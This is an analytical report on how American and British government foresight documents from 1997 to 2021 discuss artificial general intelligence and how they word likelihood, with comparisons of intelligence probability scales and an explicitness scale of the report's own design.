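# How official national foresight reports assess artificial general intelligence

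## What foresight reports are and how they express likelihood

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible long-range futures. Planners use it to find out which of their plans would still work in a world they did not expect. Several governments publish the results as reports on the next ten to thirty years, and two series are the best known. The US National Intelligence Council (NIC), which draws on all the US intelligence agencies for its assessments, issued *Global Trends* about every four years from 1997 to 2021. The British Ministry of Defence has issued *Global Strategic Trends* (GST) since 2003. The seventh edition, GST 7, came out in 2024 and looks ahead to 2055.

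Both series cover population, climate, economics, conflict and technology. Under technology, they discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Whether and when a government expects AGI affects almost anything it plans over twenty years, including schools and submarines. Foresight reports are one of several kinds of official writing about the future, and the word "likely" does not mean the same thing in all of them.

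### Who writes the reports, and for whom

*Global Trends 2040*, published in March 2021, is the seventh edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* report. The report comes out every four years because its main readers, according to the foreword by the Council's Strategic Futures Group, are policymakers early in each administration, who have a national security strategy to write. The group also consulted widely outside government, including high school students in Washington, civil society organisations in Africa and foresight practitioners in Europe and Asia. It published the report hoping to start a public conversation.

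The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) comes from the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the armed forces' in-house think tank. The report says it is written at the lowest level of classification so that as many people as possible can use it. The team included officers and civilians from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden, and consulted more than 10,000 people. According to the ministry's web page, the report is intended for people who develop long-term plans, policies and military capabilities in Britain and among its allies.

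The government uses the findings in making policy, although the ministry prints a notice that they are not official policy. Earlier editions informed Britain's National Security Strategy and its defence reviews, and early findings from GST 7 went into the government's 2023 update of its foreign and defence policy.

### What the authors disclaim

The NIC's *Global Trends* says it is "necessarily more speculative than most intelligence assessments". It also says that it gives the Council's own perspective and "does not represent the official, coordinated view" of the agencies. In a coordinated estimate, specialists from across the agencies work through the draft and their chiefs approve the text before it goes out. *Global Trends* does not have that backing. Its five scenarios for 2040 are not intended as predictions.

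Global Trends 2040 treats some subjects as more predictable than others. Its analysis has three layers. The bottom layer consists of "structural forces" in demographics, the environment, economics and technology, which the National Intelligence Council describes on the report's home page as "somewhat knowable or forecastable". The middle layer covers the dynamics of societies and states, where human choices make the outcome less certain, and the top layer contains the scenarios. This structure places AGI, which the report names without giving a date, among the more forecastable things it covers. That placement is questionable, because the people who will be sixty in 2040 were already alive and could be counted in 2021, whereas nothing comparable fixes the year in which a research programme succeeds.

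The British disclaimer goes further, starting from the premise that "predicting the future is impossible", and the ministry offers its five scenarios as hypothetical pathways. Yet the ministry also lists 22 trends and uses the word "will" in every one. Trend 8 reads, "Societies and economies will become increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent." Most people would call that a prediction, but the ministry does not predict how the trends will combine or which will prevail where they conflict.

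The short version of GST 7, from the UK Ministry of Defence, plots each trend on a chart by its impact on global security and its uncertainty. The axes run from lower to high without units, and the report describes the uncertainty as subjective. Readers can see that one trend is rated more uncertain than another, but can't work out a probability for either.

AGI fits this scheme badly. Calling it a trend would mean saying that AGI *will* arrive, which few official authors would do. Putting it in a scenario is easy, because scenarios are normally given no likelihood.

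### Estimates and the words for odds

In an intelligence estimate, which is a different sort of document from a foresight report, analysts state how likely something is and how well founded that judgment is. The vocabulary they use goes back to Sherman Kent, founder of the CIA's Office of National Estimates. *Global Trends 2040* also opens with a quotation from Kent.

*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes how Kent first noticed that people read the same expression of likelihood differently. In March 1951 his office issued an estimate which concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean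 much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had had in mind. One had meant 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent drew up a chart to match words with odds. They began with eleven phrases and gave up, because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and no reader would have heard them. The second attempt had five grades:

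- almost certain: 93 percent, give or take about 6
- probable: 75 percent, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50 percent, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30 percent, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7 percent, give or take about 5

Kent deliberately left "possible" off the chart. He wanted analysts to use it only for important matters whose odds they could not estimate, and never to modify it, as in "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility". Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", fought the whole idea. One thought he was giving language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning however carefully he wrote. He gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary, and the editors of a later reprint of his essay noted that his efforts to quantify did not prevail.

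After the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, Congress required US intelligence agencies to have someone check how their analysts expressed uncertainty, and a directive on analytic standards followed in 2007. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. It offers analysts two sets of seven terms for expressing likelihood and strongly encourages them not to mix the two.

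Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. It belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts. The bands below come from the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms (either set) | US band | British term | British band |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
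| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| likely / probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

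The American and British scales are not quite interchangeable. The American bands touch, while the British ones leave gaps. One gap includes 50 percent, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50 percent and "likely" starts at about 55. More awkwardly, the scales can describe the same probability differently. If analysts in both countries put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 40 percent, the Americans would have to call it "unlikely", while the British would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying. Kent wanted to ban phrases of that kind, although the British scale gives this one a numerical range.

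Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, and confidence is how sound the analyst thinks the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. British analysts rate their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low.

Both governments regulate more than the choice of probability words. ODNI tells analysts to address the likelihood and timing of an outcome and not to avoid hard judgments "to minimize the risk of being wrong". It also applies its standards to each product in a way that suits the product's purpose, so a twenty-year report has some leeway. The UK Government prefers words to bare percentages because, it says, a figure such as 55 percent looks more exact than the evidence usually is. PHIA expects analysts who use any other probability wording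 to explain what they mean by it. The British guidance also warns against statements such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgment without making one, although foresight scenarios take roughly this form.

### Threat assessments, risk registers and expert surveys

Three other kinds of document fall between the foresight report and the estimate, or off to one side.

The Annual Threat Assessment is the U.S. intelligence agencies' yearly public statement of current threats, required by law. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) presents the latest one as the agencies' collective view, which no edition of *Global Trends* has been. The assessment uses estimative words. According to The Star (2026), it states that Beijing "probably" will keep seeking to set the conditions for unification with Taiwan short of conflict. Under Directive 203, "probably" means a chance of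 55 to 80 percent. But the assessment deals mainly with the next year. An agency that expected AGI in 2038 would have little reason to mention it there, so a threat assessment that doesn't mention AGI is weak evidence of what the agencies think about the 2030s.

National risk registers come closest to stating likelihood in plain numbers. A register is a government's list of the emergencies it should prepare for, with a score for the likelihood and impact of each. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it sorts 95 risks into five bands of likelihood: under 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and over 25. Each figure refers to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes.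 The likelihoods cover a period of five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. The register puts the likelihood of a pandemic in which an unknown pathogen causes symptoms in up to half the population, for example, at 5 to 25 percent.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains where the figures in the 2023 register come from. For natural hazards and accidents, officials use data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they assess the adversary's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then score the result with the PHIA yardstick. They also rate their confidence in each score and show it on the chart as lines extending from the dot. The register divides low probabilities much more finely than the yardstick does, with three of its five bands fitting inside the yardstick's "remote chance"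 band. This suits rare disasters, and it shows that officials will publish small probabilities of terrible events when they think they can estimate them.

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow and continuing pressure as opposed to a sudden emergency. It does consider how AI worsens particular emergencies, above all cyber attacks, but it assesses the chronic risk in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* argues that the systemic, enduring nature of such risks makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective", and uses foresight methods instead. Its chapter on AI sets out short-term trajectories and longer-term uncertainties but attaches no likelihood to any of them. The argument suits a gradual loss of jobs better than it suits AGI, which a developer might reach in one particular year.

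An event's likelihood depends on the time window, which differs between these documents. Suppose an event has a 4 percent chance of happening in any given year. The chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − 0.96ⁿ, which is 4 percent for one year, about 18 percent for five and about 56 percent for twenty. An American analyst would call that same event "remote" over the one year of a threat assessment, "highly improbable" over the five years of a risk register and "probable" over the twenty years of *Global Trends*. A likelihood therefore means little without a time window, and comparisons between documents need to account for how far ahead each one looks.

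In a Delphi survey, the organisers ask experts when they expect a technology to arrive, show them the group's answers and ask again, usually for more than one round. The result is a year or a range of years. It records what the experts think, and a ministry can publish it without endorsing it. The median answer is not a probability, because half the panel can name a year before 2045 without any member putting the chance of AGI by then at 50 percent.

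### Why AGI is hard to score

All these methods work best when everyone can tell afterwards whether the forecast event happened. Unlike an attack on Yugoslavia, the arrival of AGI might not be obvious. The definition "AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks" leaves open which people (the average adult, or the best specialist in each field), which tasks, how many make up "most", and whether a system counts if it manages a task nine times in ten.

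Official reports do not share a definition of AGI either. The UK Government, introducing five scenarios for AI in 2030, linked AGI to the breadth of tasks a model can do at human level. It then argued that the danger comes from what a model can do and how people use it, so a model could be disruptive without being AGI. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, uses a different criterion. It says it is plausible that the coming years will bring capabilities "widely acknowledged" as AGI. By that criterion, AGI arrives when enough people agree that it has, but no one has specified how many people or which ones. The forecast gives no date beyond "the coming years", and its term "plausible" is not on the yardstick.

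If an agency wrote that AGI was "likely by 2035", two fair-minded readers could look at the same systems in 2035 and disagree about whether the judgment was correct. An author can avoid this by naming a test in advance, such as a list of occupations or a set of examinations. The estimate is then about the test, however, and some readers will say that the test doesn't measure AGI.

### A scale for explicitness

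The explicitness scale below is a common measure for editions written twenty years apart, by different people and for different purposes. It was created for this report, and no government uses it. The sentences in the right-hand column are invented examples.

| Level | What the authors do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay silent on AGI | "Automation will change factories and supply lines by 2045." |
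| 1 | Name it | "Experts disagree about the prospects for artificial general intelligence." |
| 2 | Describe it | "AGI would do most office work as well as a person does, and could upset the military balance." |
| 3 | Put it in a scenario | "In this version of 2045, three companies own AGI systems and governments rent them." |
| 4 | Date it | "We expect AGI in the early 2040s." |
| 5 | Give a likelihood by a date | "It is unlikely (20 to 45 percent) that anyone will build AGI by 2040." |

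Each document gets the level of its most explicit passage. Setting a scenario in a particular year does not qualify a document for level 4, because the year is part of the story and not an estimate that AGI will exist by then. Level 0 needs the most care, since a document may describe AGI under another name or mention it only in a glossary or annex. Only a search of the whole text can show that AGI is absent.

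The scale measures how precise a forecast is, regardless of how alarming it is. A chapter in which machines take over a government stays at level 3 if it gives neither a date nor odds. "Not for decades" reaches level 4 because it gives a rough date for AGI. A statement that there is almost no chance of AGI before 2045 reaches level 5, as does a statement that AGI is almost certain by 2030.

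## 1997 to 2018: machine intelligence in the early American and British reports

The National Intelligence Council published six editions of *Global Trends* between 1997 and January 2017. The first describes computers carrying data and guiding bombs, while the sixth includes a scenario in which AI systems make a nuclear crisis worse. The clearest official estimate of when AGI might arrive, however, came from a White House report published in October 2016.

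### 1997 and 2000: computers as a communications network

The Council circulated *Global Trends 2010* to a limited readership in February 1997 and reissued it for the public that November. It covers six trends: population, income per head, food, communications, energy and military technology. Computing appears under communications, where cheap connections and optical fibre weaken governments' control over information, and under military technology, where it helps the United States stay ahead on the battlefield. The text does not mention AI, robots or thinking machines, so it rates level 0 on the explicitness scale.

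In May 1997, between the two releases, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The Council wrote in November that its judgments still stood, citing that year's political, economic and military trends. The chess match gave it little reason to revise a report about states and refugees. Its method would have excluded AGI anyway, because the Council presented the most likely consequences of existing trends and left out surprises on the ground that sharp breaks with the past are rare.

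Within those limits, they made definite forecasts with dates, of a kind the Council later avoided. They correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would be gone from Iraq by 2010. They also predicted that North Korea would be transformed and military tension on the peninsula would end within the next 15 years, which did not happen.

The next edition was the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000). The National Foreign Intelligence Board, the committee of agency heads, approved it for publication, a formal backing that the 2017 edition disclaims. *Global Trends 2015* opens with a review of its predecessor, in which the Council conceded that it had not foreseen the financial crisis of 1997–98 and promised to look more carefully at science and technology.

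The Council looked at information technology, biotechnology, materials and nanotechnology. It expected wireless internet on hand-held devices, retinal implants and drugs tailored to a patient's genes, and thought stem cells might augment or replace brain functions. AI and robotics do not appear in the chapters on technology, the economy or governance.

The Council acknowledged that few people had predicted fifteen years earlier what information technology would do, and it called what it did not know about the coming revolution "staggering". It had fairly high confidence in its projections of population and natural resources, which came mostly from extending existing trends. It described its views on technology, which it distilled from expert opinion, as more speculative. An estimate for AGI would have belonged in this second group.

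This edition lists eight shocks under the heading "Significant Discontinuities", including violent upheaval in Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia; a terrorist coalition with access to weapons of mass destruction; an epidemic on the scale of AIDS; and the collapse of the alliance between the United States and Europe. The Council expected technology to bring large surprises, but none of the eight entries concerns a technical breakthrough. The four scenarios in the appendix depend on who gains from globalisation and whether regions compete or fight.

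### 2004 to 2012: robots and enhanced people

*Mapping the Global Future* (National Intelligence Council, 2004), the third edition, looks ahead to 2020. A chapter on the "technology revolution" covers the convergence of information technology, biology, materials and nanotechnology. The scenarios moved from the appendix into the body of the report and became short fiction: a letter from the head of the World Economic Forum, a UN secretary-general's diary, a letter from a grandson of Osama bin Laden and an exchange of messages between arms dealers. They concern globalisation, American power, a new caliphate and the spread of weapons.

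For the technology, the Council turned to RAND, a think tank whose researchers described their results as "foresights (not predictions or forecasts)". They covered the same four fields and singled out 16 applications for 2020, including cheap solar energy, rural wireless links, wearable computers and quantum cryptography. AI was not among them. The Council's view of technology could be no wider than that of the experts it asked, and it had asked them about four fields in which machine intelligence was at most a part of one.

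Robots got their own place in 2008. While preparing the fourth edition, the Council held a conference in April on disruptive civil technologies. The consultancy SRI Consulting Business Intelligence wrote the accompanying study, *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008). It defined a technology as disruptive if it could noticeably weaken or strengthen some element of US national power, even for a while, and it cut a longer list down to six:

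- biogerontechnology, which means technology to slow or treat ageing
- energy storage materials
- biofuels and bio-based chemicals
- clean coal
- service robotics
- the Internet of Things, or everyday objects connected to a network

Service robotics meant robots and unmanned vehicles used outside manufacturing, such as in elderly care or combat. AI was included as software that a more advanced robot might have. This treats intelligence as a component of a product, which is sensible for a care robot, but a program that could do most office work without a body would not have fitted under any of the six headings.

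The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* followed in November. The Council said its first report had relied mainly on experts inside the intelligence agencies, and that each later edition had drawn on larger and more varied groups. Its chairman, in a text that TRANSCEND Media Service reposted that month, wrote that the report was "not meant to be an exercise in prediction or crystal ball-gazing". Its purpose was to offer a range of possible futures and discontinuities that readers might otherwise miss. This was close to the reverse of the 1997 policy, which was to describe the most likely outcome and set surprises aside. The new policy left more room for AGI, but the four scenarios dealt with a China and Russia that displace the West, a hurricane striking New York, a war between rising powers, and politics conducted by networks of activists.

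*Global Trends 2030* came out in December 2012 and treated technology as one of six "game-changers". Its authors expected automation to remove human labour altogether from some factories, and they discussed autonomous vehicles, 3D printing and the analysis of very large data sets. They also listed eight "black swans", meaning rare events with very large effects:

- a severe pandemic
- much faster climate change
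- the collapse of the euro or the European Union
- a democratic or collapsed China
- a reformed Iran
- nuclear war, or an attack with cyber weapons or weapons of mass destruction
- a solar storm
- American withdrawal from the world

Solar storms made the list and thinking machines did not.

The report's ideas about improving human bodies caught the press's attention. Common Dreams' *US Intel Report Predicts US Decline as Global Resource Wars Rise* (2012) picked out the "superhuman" abilities that technology might give people, and noted that sceptics had called the report science fiction. One compared it to a script for a James Bond film. Defense Media Network was more favourable, saying that the Council did this sort of work extraordinarily well. Since artificial limbs and brain implants drew scepticism in 2012, a chapter on machines that outthink people would probably have drawn more. This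 gave the Council an incentive to avoid the subject, but there is no evidence that it held back for this reason.

### The White House estimate of October 2016

The Committee on Technology of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. Because the committee was advising the government on what to do about AI, it was harder to avoid the question of AGI, which several well-known industry figures had been raising in public.

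The committee distinguished narrow AI, which handles specific tasks such as translation or driving, from general AI. It defined general AI as a notional future system whose behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". This is a stricter test than matching people at most cognitive tasks, so it implies a later date. The committee said it agreed with the consensus of private-sector experts that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades."

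This statement reaches level 4. "At least decades" must mean two decades or more, so the committee was ruling out AGI before the autumn of 2036. It gave no probability. "Will not" sounds close to certain, but the directive that ties American analysts' terms for likelihood to percentages applies to intelligence agencies, and this was a committee of science officials.

The committee consulted people in the field through public workshops and written comments, and it gave two arguments for its estimate. The first was that a wide gap separated narrow systems from general ones, and that decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow AI had made little headway. The second was that AI researchers had a record of excessive optimism. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players within ten years, but this took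 forty years, until Deep Blue did it. Early forecasts about machine translation had also been too optimistic.

The historical argument shows that some experts named dates that were too early, and a government could reasonably discount similar claims. But the argument is weaker than it looks, because experts had also named dates that were too late. In March 2016, seven months before the report, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, when many specialists had thought such a win was about ten years away.

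More importantly, the committee's own evidence does not show a consensus. In a note to the estimate, the committee said expert opinion ranged from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries in the future. Elsewhere it cited a survey in which half the respondents gave AGI at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040.

That survey was Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They asked 549 people when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and 170 replied. Three of the four groups surveyed were drawn from conferences and an AI association, and the fourth was made up of the most-cited researchers. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance by 2022, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The sample may have leaned towards people who took the idea seriously, because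 fewer than a third replied and one group was recruited at conferences on AGI. The survey's definition was also less demanding than the committee's. Even so, someone who gives a 10 percent chance by 2022 and a 50 percent chance by 2040 presumably puts the chance by 2036 well above zero, at a level that might well count as "unlikely" on the American scale. A fair summary of the survey would have been "unlikely before 2036" rather than "will not be achieved".

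The committee called such predictions highly uncertain, though useful if someone repeated the surveys often enough to track changes of opinion. It also suggested forecasting tournaments. When it asked researchers what would show that general AI was getting closer, they gave three kinds of answer: success at broader and less structured tasks, the merging of different AI methods into one system, and the solution of technical problems such as transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. The committee recommended that officials watch for milestones at home and abroad and report them to senior members of the administration.

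The report concluded that worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on policy for the time being, because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. Those policies were to deal with today's problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund long-term research. If that is right, the predicted date of AGI hardly matters, and neither does how little evidence supports it. The argument seems plausible for research funding, but much less so for commitments that run for twenty years, because AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2080 call for different plans.

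### January 2017: *Paradox of Progress*

Three months later the National Intelligence Council published its sixth edition, *Paradox of Progress*, and AI now appeared throughout the report. The Council wrote that automation and AI threatened to change industries faster than economies could adjust, and that they put "vast swaths" of jobs at risk, including white-collar ones. It expected international institutions to struggle to keep up. In the technology annex, it wrote that AI and robotics could speed up technological change "beyond any past experience".

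The Council was less sure about employment than the main text suggests. According to a study cited in a box in the annex, automation and AI could replace 45 percent of the activities people are paid to do, including some of the work of doctors and senior executives. The same box adds that earlier fears of widespread displacement had "proven unfounded". That historical argument works for tools that take over some tasks and leave others for people to move to. AGI would leave many fewer such tasks, and the Council did not discuss that case.

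*Paradox of Progress* refers to human-level machines only by implication. In a passage on regulation, the Council judged that without standards the development and use of AI, "even if less capable than human intellect", was likely to be inherently dangerous to humans. That phrase implies that the Council also had in mind AI at least as capable as human intellect. The Council also wrote that existential risks from some applications were "real", and named synthetic biology, genome editing and AI. The health section of the annex mentions that new ways of observing neurons might help engineers build "brain-like systems".

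None of this describes AGI, and the glossary defines climate, populism and several kinds of migrant but not AI. Level 1 is a fair rating, if slightly generous, because the Council alluded to human-level AI without naming it. Oddly, the Council called danger from unregulated AI "likely" but offered no judgment on whether or when machines would match people.

AI plays a part in two of the three scenarios:

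- In "Islands", an economist looks back from about 2028. AI has disrupted more industries than economists expected, and displaced workers have pushed governments out of trade agreements. Things then improve, partly because people working with machines turn out to be more creative than machines alone.
- In "Orbits", a former national security adviser recalls a war between India and Pakistan in 2028. AI systems advising the two militaries misread signals meant to deter as signs of aggression, and one side uses a nuclear weapon.

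The third scenario, "Communities", is the memoir of a Canadian mayor in 2035 and does not mention AI. "Islands" implicitly assumes that there will be no AGI by 2028, because teams of people and machines still do better than machines alone, which means that machines have not overtaken people. The machines in "Orbits" are dangerous because they understand too little.

The Council left surprises out of its 1997 report on principle, but its 2017 report used invented newspaper articles, with dates, to illustrate sudden breaks. The six in the main text describe a hacker who paralyses online shopping, riots by gig workers, a Chinese base on a Fijian island, drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels, a Bangladeshi attempt to cool the climate, and African growth overtaking Asia's. None of the articles is about a breakthrough in AI.

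### Why the year left the title

Unlike earlier editions, *Paradox of Progress* had no year in its title. The Council's chairman, Gregory Treverton, explained in his opening letter that a year "conveys a false precision". According to the methodological note, a single year also would not have fit the edition's two time frames, which were five years for the incoming administration and twenty for long-range planning.

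The Council still used specific numbers elsewhere in the same report. It put the world's population at 8.8 billion in 2035 and Japan's median age that year at 52.4, and it set a fictional pandemic in 2023. It was precise when it had demographic data or was telling a story, but predictions about technology fit neither case. The Council called predicting technology's effects "a hard game". It cited cold fusion, which had not arrived long after people first promised it, and gene editing, which had moved faster than experts imagined.

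Dropping the year continued a longer move away from prediction. The series began by describing the most likely outcome, then added scenarios in an appendix, and later moved them into the main text. It disclaimed prediction in 2008 and removed the year from the cover in 2017. AI was becoming more prominent over the same years, so the Council began writing seriously about machine intelligence when it was least inclined to say when anything would happen. The year returned in the next edition, *Global Trends 2040*.

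### The British editions, and how the two countries differ

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* looked further ahead. The third edition, published in 2007, covered the period to 2036, and the fourth (2010), fifth (2014) and sixth (2018) ran to 2040, 2045 and 2050. Like the American reports, the series covered human enhancement early, and the 2007 edition raised the possibility of an information chip wired to the user's brain by 2035. The 2014 edition judged it likely that robots would be as common in 2045 as computers were in 2014. The sixth edition, *The Future Starts Today*, discusses how AI could affect both work and war.

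The table places the documents on the explicitness scale. "Open" means that the passages discussed here do not settle the level.

| Document | Looks ahead to | Machines in it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2010* (1997) | 2010 | communications networks, guided weapons | 0 |
| *Global Trends 2015* (2000) | 2015 | no AI or robots in the technology chapter | open, probably 0 |
| *Mapping the Global Future* (2004) | 2020 | converging technologies | open |
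| *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008) | 2025 | service robots | open |
| *Global Trends 2025* (2008) | 2025 | the background study covers service robots | open |
| *Global Trends 2030* (2012) | 2030 | factory automation, human augmentation | open |
| *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) | no fixed year | general AI, "at least decades" away | 4 |
| *Paradox of Progress* (2017) | about 2035 | AI, with human-level AI implied | at least 1 |
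| *Global Strategic Trends*, third to sixth editions (2007–2018) | 2036 to 2050 | brain implants, robots, AI in work and war | open |

The American and British reports differ most clearly in how far ahead they look. American editions covered the next 13 years in 1997 and about 20 in 2017, while British ones covered about 30. The White House committee's view was that AGI would not arrive before 2036, so an American report reaching to about 2035 could leave AGI out and still be consistent with the government's own estimate. A British report reaching to 2050 could not omit AGI on the same grounds, because 14 years of its window fell after the earliest date the committee allowed. British writers therefore had more reason to discuss AGI, even if officials in both countries had agreed completely about the technology.

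## The 2021 US report names AGI and gives no date

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (March 2021), the last edition before the series ended, names AGI, which the 2017 edition had only implied. The term appears only in the technology chapter, which defines it and includes it on a chart. The rest of the report describes AI as a tool that changes work, weapons and surveillance.

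### A definition about learning

The National Intelligence Council's *Technology* chapter defines AI as "the demonstration of cognition and creative problem solving by machines". AI ranges from narrow AI, which solves specific problems, to AGI, a possible future system that "may match or exceed" a person's capacity to understand and learn.

Most definitions of AGI are about tasks. According to *AGI*, a briefing from METR, which tests advanced AI models, the term commonly means a system that would match or exceed people at "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". A system trained on most of the world's writing might do office work as well as a person but need far more examples to learn anything new. It would be AGI by the common definition but arguably not by the Council's. Systems that meet the two definitions could arrive years apart, so a date for AGI would have meant little unless the Council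 also explained how it would measure learning.

METR also quotes a definition from work on international security in 1997, the year of the first *Global Trends*. It covers AI systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. This definition might have suited the Council's readers better, because an official can visit a factory or a headquarters and see whether machines are doing the work, but can't observe "understanding" as directly.

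The Council comes closest to a forecast with the word "may" in its definition of AGI. The word implies only that AGI is possible, and it is not one of the terms for likelihood in Directive 203.

### The chart from 1970 to 2060

A chart in the National Intelligence Council's *Technology* chapter shows the "trajectory of artificial intelligence". Time runs along the bottom from 1970 to 2060, and the other axis, "machine intelligence", has no units. The Council plotted six narrow systems, each of which performs one specific task:

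- aeroplane autopilot
- antilock brakes
- email spam filters
- voice recognition
- facial recognition
- autonomous vehicles

The chart also includes AGI, described as something that would match or exceed "human capability and intelligence". It has no year beside it, only the label "AGI emergence and capability are unclear". Without that label, readers might infer a date from AGI's position on the time axis.

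The axis continues for twenty years after 2040, where the report's outlook ends. The Council could therefore have indicated whether it expected AGI before or after 2040, but it did not. For a planner using a report about the next two decades, the most useful thing to know about AGI is whether it will arrive in that period.

The report describes both the "emergence" of AGI (whether and when it will appear) and its "capability" (what it could do) as "unclear". Calling its capability unclear is a little odd, because the definition already requires AGI to at least equal a person, which leaves open only how far it might exceed people. The caption omits even that possibility, describing AGI as a system that "may match" human capacity without adding "or exceed".

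The chart also has no category between narrow and general AI. In June 2020, nine months before the report's date, OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write simple code without separate training for each. It was well short of AGI but did more than one specific task. The White House committee of 2016 had advised officials to watch for this sort of progress, but the 2021 chart doesn't show whether the gap between narrow and general AI is closing.

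### The odds for everything else

The Council said much more about other technologies. The table shows some of the forecasts from its technology and economics chapters, with the percentages that Directive 203 gives for the likelihood terms they use. The percentages are only a guide, because the Council may have used the terms more loosely in a foresight report.

| Forecast | Wording | Directive 203 band |
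|---|---|---|
| Greater connectivity makes people, institutions and governments more vulnerable to cyber attack | almost certainly | 95–99% |
| Automation, including by AI, spreads quickly in large economies with ageing workforces | almost certainly | 95–99% |
| Governments routinely service, assemble and manufacture things in orbit by 2040 | probably | 55–80% |
| Biotechnology contributes significantly to economic growth over two decades | likely | 55–80% |
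| Biotechnology helps societies reduce disease, hunger and the use of petrochemicals by 2040 | most likely | not a term in the directive |
| AGI emerges | unclear | not a term in the directive |

The National Intelligence Council published a figure for biotechnology even though the field has no settled definition. It described biotechnology as "potentially affecting 20 percent of global economic activity by 2040", an estimate based on how fast the bioeconomy was growing relative to GDP. American officials put biotechnology at about 5.1 percent of the US economy in 2019, while European and UN estimates, which used a broader definition, went as high as 10 percent of Europe's. Twenty percent is therefore about four times the starting share or twice it, depending on the definition.

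AGI has no growth rate to extend, which is a better reason to treat it differently, but the Council gave a date for work in orbit, which also had little track record. It wrote that governments "probably" would be doing such work routinely by 2040, even though it thought the industry might need government support to get started. That forecast gives both a likelihood and a date, which is level 5 on the explicitness scale.

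Engineers in 2021 knew roughly how to refuel a satellite, but nobody knew what it would take to build a machine that learns as well as a person. That difference justifies a wide range of uncertainty about AGI, but it doesn't obviously justify giving no range, since "unlikely" in Directive 203 already covers probabilities from 20 to 45 percent.

### What the economics chapter implies

The report comes closest to an estimate in its economics chapter, which does not mention AGI. There the National Intelligence Council judged that new technologies were "likely" to create more jobs than they destroyed over the next twenty years. It cited studies projecting that automation would eliminate 9 percent of existing jobs and radically change about a third within 15 to 20 years. It expected automation to affect doctors, lawyers, engineers and university teachers.

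The Council based its optimism on past waves of innovation, as it had in 2017, but this time it also included an objection. In a box on whether 2040 could be "jobless", it reported that some economists wondered whether job losses might persist because AI would continuously disrupt labour markets as machines rapidly became more sophisticated. The objection is stronger if AGI arrives, because a machine that learns as well as a person could also learn the new jobs.

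If "likely" has its usual meaning of 55 to 80 percent, the Council left a 20 to 45 percent chance that technology would not create more jobs than it destroyed by about 2040. That chance has to cover every future in which AGI has put large numbers of people out of work. The chance of AGI itself could be higher, because AGI might arrive in 2039, too late to affect the figures, or might create jobs. Still, the estimate suggests that the Council was not planning around mass unemployment caused by AGI.

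The report also cited a study that found AI could add 1.2 percent a year to global GDP if 70 percent of companies adopted some form of it by 2030. Sustained for twenty years, that would make the world economy roughly a quarter larger than it would otherwise be. This would be a very large effect for a new technology, though perhaps a modest one for AI that matched human intelligence. The Council compared the likely delay before such gains appeared with the delays that followed electricity and information technology.

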